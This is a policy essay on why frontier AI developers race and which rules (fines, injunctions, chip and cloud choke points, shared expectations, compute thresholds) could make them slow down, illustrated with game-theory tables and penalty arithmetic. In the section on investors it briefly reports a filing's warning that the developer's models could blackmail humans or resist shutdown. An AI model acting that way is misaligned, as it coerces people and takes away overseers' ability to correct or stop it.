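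Customers' influence is harder to judge. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that developers invest less in alignment than their own self-interest warrants, and that investing more would increase their sales. This is plausible for customers like a bank that wants to give an AI agent access to its accounts. But customers also pay for capability, and they can't see how a developer uses its models internally, so their influence, like that of reputation, probably stays weak until something goes publicly wrong.

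Developers' staff have some leverage because they can see what happens inside the company and rivals are eager to hire them. In July, more than a thousand of them used a little of that leverage by signing a public letter about the pace of development. All of these pressures belong in the baseline.

### The race as a game

Rivalry is the hardest mechanism to judge from outside, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A simple game illustrates this. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to show restraint. A's payoffs are invented numbers that represent everything it cares about, including profit, market position and its own losses if something goes badly wrong. B's payoffs mirror A's.

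| Outcome | A's payoff with no rule | If racing costs 2.5 | If racing costs 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A races, B shows restraint | 10 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Both race | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A shows restraint, B races | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both race, or both show restraint | Both show restraint |

With no rule, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B shows restraint, racing gets A 10 instead of 8, and if B races, racing gets A 4 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 8 they'd get if both showed restraint. They won't keep a promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking it even if it fully trusts the other to keep it.

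Suppose any developer that races loses 2.5 from its payoff, through something such as an expected fine, departing customers, or a greater chance of a disaster that ruins the company. A now prefers restraint if B shows restraint, by 8 to 7.5, but still prefers to race if B races, by 1.5 to 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is a better than even chance that B will.

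If racing carries a cost of 3.5, each developer holds back regardless of what the other does. But the dilemma remains if the cost is 1, because racing alone still yields a payoff of 9 and the developers would treat the fine as a business expense.

A penalty too mild to stop a company from racing while its competitors race may still be enough if each company can see that the others are complying. But companies that have been racing for years may expect their competitors to keep racing, and in that case the milder penalty changes nothing.

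### Two formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the teams' enmity, or how much each minds losing.

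When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

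More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. In a successor model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below the maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's.

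If the firms start level at the threshold and race, their profits grow faster than if both keep pace with safety, by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk from racing is below that figure, racing pays better than joint restraint and restraint can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. Only when the risk is above this higher figure does a leader gain by slowing down against a rival that won't. (The risk here is a single rate that stands in for a danger which may grow as the race goes on.)

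In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which lies between them, so both racing and pacing are stable. If its rival always races, a firm that is slightly ahead earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up. That tiny difference is enough to keep the race going. The three ranges of risk correspond to the three columns of the table.

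Here, timely information about rivals helps sustain pacing. If firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag, a firm can quietly build up a lead before the other responds, so in much of the middle range pacing survives only if the lag is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and so how much safety to give up, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed speed and can respond if one isn't. A transparency rule for frontier AI could easily reveal both kinds of information. The successor model suggests that a drafter should care most about early notice of what developers are doing with unreleased models.

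Neither model shows which range the real companies are in. Nobody has measured e or α for OpenAI, and both models leave out governments, staff and customers.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In the first and middle columns of the table, developers who are racing would prefer that everyone slowed down. If real developers are in that position, some should say so. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures within about a day. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

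Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A count that thezvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

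Critics read this differently, because signing the letter didn't require anyone to slow down. It asked for tools that might slow development later. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists among the complaints that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This complaint doesn't rule out a collective-action problem, since a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing while asking for a rule that stops everyone. A company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same. In process-tracing terms, the letter passes a hoop test for the collective-action account but is not a smoking gun.

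Self-interest is a more specific explanation. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive called for a slower race, and slowing everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's lead. But this doesn't fully explain the reaction, because the companies behind should have objected, and Altman, whose company Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, responded favourably. So did Elon Musk, although thezvi had found his AI company's staff conspicuously missing from the July letter. The established companies could still share an interest in rules that keep newcomers out, which is the charge of regulatory capture.

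Their next step is somewhat better evidence, and it slightly favours the critics. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. They signed it seventeen days after endorsing a slower pace. This isn't proof of bad faith, because the White House may not have wanted a speed limit and competition law may have made the companies cautious. Stronger evidence would be a company lobbying for a particular bill that would cost it money or slow its work.

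### Is rivalry the binding constraint?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Gan's model allows a rough check on how much a developer would lose by slowing down alone. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab that arrives six weeks after two rivals that arrive together has a 31% chance of winning, down only slightly from 33%. If it arrives a year late, its chance falls to 17%. Rivalry may therefore be a good reason to refuse a long pause but a poor one to refuse a two-week wait. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce a fast race, and real customers may penalize lateness more than the model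 does.

Assessors can't easily observe whether developers slow down when rivalry eases, because it has hardly eased. The closest case came earlier in 2026, when Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Their competitors had a little less to fear during those weeks, and an assessor could check whether any of them spent longer on testing. But a few weeks is short compared with a training schedule, and blocking customers' access to a model doesn't stop its developer from working on the next one.

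In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, and appetite for risk alone didn't explain them. This supports the idea that competitive pressure can lead to unsafe development, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is among developers, because companies have much more at stake than people playing a game.

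Developers' workarounds seem to be the best evidence that rivalry sustains their current conduct. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards when a rival lacks them would have been of little use to a company that didn't feel pressed by rivals. The July letter was also a workaround, since it was an attempt to get from the government what no company would do alone.

The remaining test needs a frontier developer with no close rivals, and there isn't one. A partial substitute is to compare the same company's conduct when it is ahead and when it is behind. Anthropic delayed training its next model in the autumn, around the time of its stock market listing and when, by Karpf's account, it was ahead. The delay fits rivalry better than investor pressure as an explanation for developers' conduct, but it is one case.

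On this evidence, rivalry is probably the main reason developers scale as fast as they do. But the gains from using new models early in their own research are enough to explain why they do that, even without rivalry.

It would still be a mistake to put a percentage on rivalry's share, because Gan's estimate of it depends on the order of the calculation. In the model, two forces make labs race: the prize for arriving early, and each lab's failure to count the danger it creates for the others. Racing labs are assumed to put 50% of their compute into making models more capable and to face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, the chance is 6%. Removing the prize first closes 91% of that gap, but if each lab first has to count the full danger, the prize accounts for only 39% of it. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so either one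 alone produces much less racing than both together.

Growth diagnostics has the same weakness. Lippolis reports that one economist asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two, and also warns that the method can miss constraints that start to bind only later. A waiting period for every frontier AI developer would remove much of the fear of falling behind. Each developer would still lose the research its newest model could have done during the wait, and that loss would grow as the models improved.

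## Identifying what would make developers comply

A waiting period is a burden on a developer even if every rival waits too, so an assessor has to explain why the developer would comply. It might fear a penalty. It might need something that somebody else can withhold, such as chips. It might be content to wait as long as its rivals do, or its customers and staff might insist on it. These reasons work under different conditions and fail in different ways.

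### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. A company that cares only about its average profit will therefore comply if

*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach*

A developer pays a penalty only if somebody notices the breach, an official decides to sue, and a court agrees. If each step succeeds half the time, the developer pays in one case out of eight, so the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain to deter the breach.

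SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. European fines can be much larger. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

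Suppose a legislature enacted a 60-day waiting period and copied one of these clauses to enforce it. The gain from skipping the wait is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If being a week further ahead is worth 5% of a week's revenue, or about $65 million, skipping the whole 60 days is worth about $560 million. The 5% is a guess, and Anthropic's profits can't be used to refine it, because the company made an operating loss that quarter.

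The EU ceiling on a fine depends on the developer's revenue for the full preceding year. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's revenue will be about $50 billion, and a fine decided in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. A fine decided in 2026 would depend on 2025 revenue, which was less than a tenth of that, so the ceiling would be about $120 million.

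| Penalty clause | Most that Anthropic would pay for one breach | Chance of the full penalty needed to deter a breach worth one week | Chance needed to deter a breach worth 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough | Even certainty isn't enough |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million if it is a repeat | Even certainty isn't enough | Even certainty isn't enough |
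| EU AI Act, fine decided in 2026 | About $120 million | 54% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| EU AI Act, fine decided in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 4% | 37% |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Counting each day of the breach as a separate violation wouldn't help much. The penalties for sixty days would then total at most $60 million under SB 53 and $178 million under the RAISE Act, compared with a gain of $560 million.

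Legislators originally proposed higher penalties. A California State Assembly analysis records a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cut in that act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million. On these assumptions, even the original amounts would have been too small to deter a single breach of this kind.

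Because the maximum penalties in the two EU rows are based on the previous year's turnover, they are lowest, relative to what is at stake, for the fastest-growing companies.

The American penalty ceilings may still be high enough for the duties the laws now contain. If a safety report costs $200,000 of staff time, a $1 million penalty deters a developer from skipping it once the chance of paying exceeds 20%. That threshold is higher if the report would reveal something embarrassing. A legislature that adds an expensive duty to one of these laws should therefore write a new penalty clause for it.

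These conclusions depend heavily on the guess about what a week's lead is worth. In Gan's model of the race, arriving six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of winning by about two percentage points. If winning were worth $1 trillion, each week would be worth about $3.3 billion, and none of the fines in the table would deter even a one-week breach. An assessor could narrow the range by finding out what developers pay to get chips delivered earlier, since that shows how much money they will give up to save time.

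To find out whether fines change what developers do, an assessor needs a case where the fines changed but the duties didn't. This happened in the EU, where the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026, a year after the duties did. If developers' testing and reporting look the same before and after that date, the fines probably have little effect. A sudden improvement would suggest that the fines work, although the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier could also explain it.

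### Daily fines, personal liability and injunctions

A daily fine grows with the length of the breach, as the developer's gain does. On the assumptions above, a day's lead is worth about $9.3 million, so deterring a developer with an even chance of getting caught would take a fine of about $19 million a day. The fine deters much less if it runs only from the day officials discover the breach. If they discover a 60-day breach on day 40, the developer pays for 20 days and keeps the gain from all 60. But once officials have found the breach, the developer is almost certain to pay for each further day, so a daily fine above $9.3 million gives it a reason to stop, which a single fine does not.

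The EU's Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments without setting a rate. New York sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a large developer that fails to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts. A full year of that penalty would equal about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

Much smaller fines can deter a breach if executives are personally liable, because an executive receives only part of the company's gain. If a breach is worth $65 million to the company, an executive who owns 1% of it gains $650,000. A 20% chance of a $5 million personal fine would cost that executive $1 million on average, so they would do better financially to refuse. If the company faced the fine instead, its average cost would also be $1 million, but it would gain the full $65 million. However, a founder who owns 10% of the company would gain $6.5 million and might take the risk. A company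 can also undo personal liability by getting somebody junior to sign or, unless the law forbids it, by paying the executive's fine. The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to companies.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, cuts off the gain from a breach instead of adding a cost. If a judge stops the breach on day 10, the developer has gained about $93 million instead of $560 million. If the developer defies the order, the judge can keep raising the penalties until it complies. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. California's suit against OpenAI asks for court-ordered changes, but it relies on older laws.

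An injunction has to come quickly to be useful, because a judge can order researchers to stop using a model but can't make them forget what they learned from it.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker shows that raising the chance works better only on offenders who like risk, while raising the penalty works better on those who dislike it. Since inspectors cost money and writing a larger fine into a statute costs nothing, the cheapest policy in theory would combine very few inspections with an enormous fine.

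If the chance of punishment were 1%, deterring the 60-day breach would require a fine of $56 billion, more than Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue. A court would hesitate to impose it, and the developer would know that. Becker mentions that harsh criminal sentences can similarly make judges and juries unwilling to convict.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, state that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, citing criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research. They conclude that governments may gain more by investing in monitoring than by raising penalties. Nagin's review is about crime, and the finding may not fully apply to companies, whose legal departments may weigh risks more carefully than a typical offender does. There are still reasons to expect a similar pattern among AI developers. Being caught can lead to an injunction,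 bad publicity and lost customers as well as a fine, and effective monitoring also reassures developers that their rivals are complying.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. New York has addressed enforcement fairly well. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay its running costs, so the office doesn't have to compete for tax money. But the office will need people who understand model training, and having a budget doesn't guarantee that it can hire them.

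### Choke points

A choke point is an input or permission that developers need and that few suppliers or authorities control. A developer facing a fine can decide that breaking the rule is worth the money, but whoever controls a choke point decides whether the developer can proceed. For example, a company without chips can't train a model, even if it is willing to break the law.

Chips are the usual example. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Nvidia controls 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this concentration with nuclear technology, and finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide,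 while each good covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59. Belfield suggests that governments could let a company accumulate large numbers of the newest chips only if it accepts oversight.

The deterrence condition still applies, because the supplier has to obey the rule, but the supplier has much less to gain from a breach. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell those a banned customer ordered to someone else, so it loses very little by following the rule.

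The main gap in a ban on new chip purchases is the chips a developer already owns. Unless those chips can be controlled remotely, the ban may not affect the developer until it needs the next generation. Google also designs its own chips, so a government would have to act on the factory that makes them. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge concentrations of chips, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his argument.

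Cutting off cloud services can work faster, because a developer that rents its compute can lose it in a day. Tsai also quotes The Register's report that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on companies that are both its customers and its competitors. Such a supplier would lose income by cutting Anthropic off but gain as a competitor, so the government would have to make sure the supplier was acting on an official order and not on a pretext. Cutting off cloud services would not affect a developer that runs its own data centres.

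Governments can also close off a market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU, wherever its developer is based. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a ban would cost it about $260 million in sales a week. Even if half of that would have been spent on serving those customers, Anthropic would lose twice the assumed value of a week's lead. But a European sales ban can't stop a company in San Francisco from using a model for its own research, which is the use a waiting period is meant to delay.

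Some permissions resemble choke points but don't let anyone stop the developer. The RAISE Act forbids a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current ownership and contact statement on file. The specific penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. Nobody at the state office can switch the model off, so in practice the requirement is a small daily fine. An assessor can identify a real choke point by asking who, by name or job title, could stop the activity without the developer's help.

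Anthropic's suspension of two models in 2026 to comply with export controls is some evidence that the US government can make a leading company suspend its models, at least for customers and for a few weeks. A longer suspension would also hurt the government, which wants US companies to lead. If developers think the government would never impose one, the threat won't influence them.

### Changing what developers expect of each other

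Penalties and choke points both depend on officials doing their jobs. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu argues that a law works by changing what people expect of each other, including what they expect of the enforcers and what the enforcers expect of everyone else. Economists usually treat a law as something that changes the payoffs, since a fine makes speeding more expensive. Basu objects that writing a law down changes nothing physical. A driver is fined only if a police officer chooses to stop the car and a court chooses to uphold the ticket, and they have their own reasons for acting or not. Basu concludes that any behavior a law produces would have been possible without it if people had held the same expectations.

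The rule about which side of the road to drive on is the simplest case. Drivers keep to it mainly because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same.

Frontier developers could be in a similar position. In the earlier race game, with a penalty of 2.5 for racing, each developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If each puts that chance at 20%, racing has an average payoff of 2.7 and restraint 2.4, so both race. Suppose a law then requires both to stop on the same date, and each raises its estimate to 70%. The average payoff is now 5.9 for restraint and 5.7 for racing, so both stop, although the penalty for racing has not changed.

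This can't work if racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as it is in the game with no added penalty. Someone then has to make racing less attractive, which again requires enforcers.

The same law, agency and penalty can produce two stable outcomes, one in which every developer breaches the rule and one in which every developer complies. Suppose five developers would each gain $65 million from a breach, the penalty is $200 million, and the agency detects every breach but has the staff to bring only one case a year. If all five breach, each has a 20% chance of paying the penalty, which costs $40 million on average, so they all keep breaching. If four comply, the fifth would be certain to pay $200 million for a breach, so it complies too. In this example, a developer should comply if it expects no more than two of the others to breach.

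An agency with few staff should probably concentrate on the first months of a new rule, when developers are still forming their expectations. California may have missed that opportunity with SB 53, because other developers will have noticed that the state has not used the law against OpenAI, even though a watchdog has publicly accused the company twice.

A law can change developers' expectations only if it covers every important rival, makes the required conduct clear, and lets developers see whether the others are complying. Developers also have to believe that the law will last. The federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws could weaken a state law even before winning a case, by making developers doubt that the law will survive.

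An assessor can check whether developers change their conduct as soon as a law passes, before any official could punish them. If they do, the reason may be what they expect their rivals to do, but fear of a future penalty would also produce early compliance. Stronger evidence would be a developer's internal plans that made its own delay depend on what the others did, because fear of a penalty wouldn't make a plan depend on rivals.

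### Insurers, investors, customers and staff

People outside government can also punish a developer that breaks the rule, usually by charging it more or refusing to do business with it. To do this, they need to know about the breach, care about it, and have something the developer wants.

Insurers only partly meet the last condition. They can demand an audit before offering cover and charge careless companies more. But a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can pay ordinary claims itself, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. Insurance is more promising for smaller developers, or if a law requires developers to have it.

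Investors have more influence over what companies disclose than over how fast they develop AI. Anthropic's share-offer filing warned that its models could blackmail humans or resist being shut down, according to the reports Tsai collects. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, which gives them good reason to disclose such risks. Shareholders can't easily make Anthropic change its pace, because its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust appoints most of the board. This also makes investor pressure a slightly weaker explanation for Anthropic's current pace, although investors can still sell their shares.

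Governments can also influence developers as customers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that companies compete on whatever measures public agencies use when they buy. An agency could buy only from developers that let an auditor examine how they use new models internally, which ordinary customers couldn't check. The agency loses this leverage if it needs the model more than the developer needs the contract.

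Professional duty is weak in this industry. A structural engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise, but AI researchers don't need a licence. A law could create a similar duty by requiring a named safety officer to sign each risk report.

Employees matter most for detection. Suppose 50 people know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If the law protects only 25 of them and the rest stay silent, it falls to 40%. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that SB 53 bars developers from stopping covered employees who report a violation or a danger to the public. The State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from that protection. (Real employees aren't independent, since one person's report or punishment influences the rest.)

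### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry is one of the best tests of whether companies will restrain themselves without any sanction. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

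In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Federal law already required facilities to report their toxic emissions. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type.

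Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. There was no significant difference in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time. So the study gives fairly good evidence that membership didn't make firms improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

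Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. An observer who looked only at members would have seen their pollution fall and might have credited the programme. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, and that the programme may have improved things they didn't measure, such as worker safety.

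Their explanation is that membership relieved the pressure on careless companies by letting them look like careful ones. The frontier safety frameworks could have the same effect if the public can't tell a strict one from a loose one.

US nuclear power companies had a more successful programme. King and Lenox cite research crediting the industry's own safety institute with reducing the risk of accidents. There were fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much more fiercely, and no US regulator has a standing power to shut a developer down. Responsible Care is therefore probably the better guide to what voluntary AI commitments will do.

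The chemical industry later moved in the same direction as nuclear power. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on this research, concludes that programmes work better when an outsider can apply pressure and an impartial party checks compliance.

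### Matching rules to mechanisms

A rule with a large penalty can still fail to address why developers act as they do. The table matches the mechanisms behind their current conduct with the rules that act on them. Its last row covers existing pressure for restraint, which a rule can strengthen.

| Mechanism | Rules that act on it | What could leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that rivals will get ahead | The same limit for every frontier developer from the same date, with early notice of what each is doing | An important rival is outside the law, or can hide a breach |
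| Revenue and investors | Fines that rise with revenue, loss of market access, conditions on government contracts | A fixed fine that is small beside the gain |
| Money committed to chips and data centres | Limits on chip purchases or cloud access; a limit on research alone largely avoids this mechanism, because the chips can serve customers | Chips that the developer already owns |
| Usefulness of new models in research | A waiting period, a research compute cap, an injunction against internal use | Nobody outside can see how the developer uses its models |
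| Beliefs about the danger and about rivals | Incident reports, outside testing, prompt enforcement against the first breach | Officials ignore public accusations, or the law looks temporary |
| Competition law, which discourages joint restraint | A statute that orders the restraint, or official permission for a joint agreement | The scheme stays voluntary and has no official permission |
| Pressure for restraint from customers and staff | Audits, published incident reports, broad protection for whistleblowers | Careful and careless developers look alike from outside |

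## Testing a compute threshold

Penalties, choke points and audits affect only the developers that a rule covers, and most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers those are. A threshold constrains developers only through the duties it triggers, so an assessor can't judge it without knowing what those duties are. In the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, crossing a threshold can trigger monitoring, a licence requirement or a ban on training.

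### The main thresholds and the models above them

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes heavier duties on the developers of such models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same threshold into state law.

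The newest public count that names the models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, and runs to mid-2025. It lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP from 12 developers, including 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. xAI's later Grok 4 would be the third. Its training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

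The numbers for December 2026 are almost certainly higher, but only forecasts are available. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the European threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Companies are the ones that have to comply, and their number should grow more slowly than the number of models because each company releases several.

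### Why compute says less and less about capability

Legislators care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough proxy for that. Three things make it even less accurate.

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. For example, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train.

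Developers can also spend more compute when someone uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute to answer. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts this extra compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a real case, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that reasons before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

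A developer that replaces training compute with longer reasoning uses more compute on every answer. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ and compensates with 100,000 extra tokens of reasoning per answer. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the extra reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer, so the developer uses less compute overall until the model has produced about five billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a model used only for a developer's own research, or run by a criminal group for itself, might never reach it. The substitution is therefore most attractive for some of the uses that worry legislators most.

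The third route is to start from a model that someone else has trained. *Thomson* (2026) presents two models that their developer made by further training existing ones. The developer counts 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, and concludes that the stricter duties don't apply.

### How fast a line erodes

Suppose a capability that worries legislators takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how these rates would affect a fixed threshold, with a middle row for a factor of 10.

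| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until the capability fits under the EU's 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 7 months |

Under American state law, the capability drops below the line almost at once in every row, because it starts exactly there.

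The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The ones near 3 mostly describe pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. The estimate of 60 describes how quickly others can match a capability with less compute after a leader first reaches it, and it includes the later stages of training. Followers have an easier job because they can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute.

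The data are also thin. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon score too well on any given test for it to distinguish between them, so many trend lines are based on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The 60 is a weighted average, and the median of the same data is 16. One common method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any moment. Without that assumption, the estimated rate could be as much as nine times slower.

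Scale may explain some of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the efficiency advantage of newer designs over older ones grew with the size of the training run. A modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this holds for much larger runs, some of what looks like steady progress comes from developers building bigger models, and a developer training far below the threshold benefits less from newer designs. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a long way below any legal threshold.

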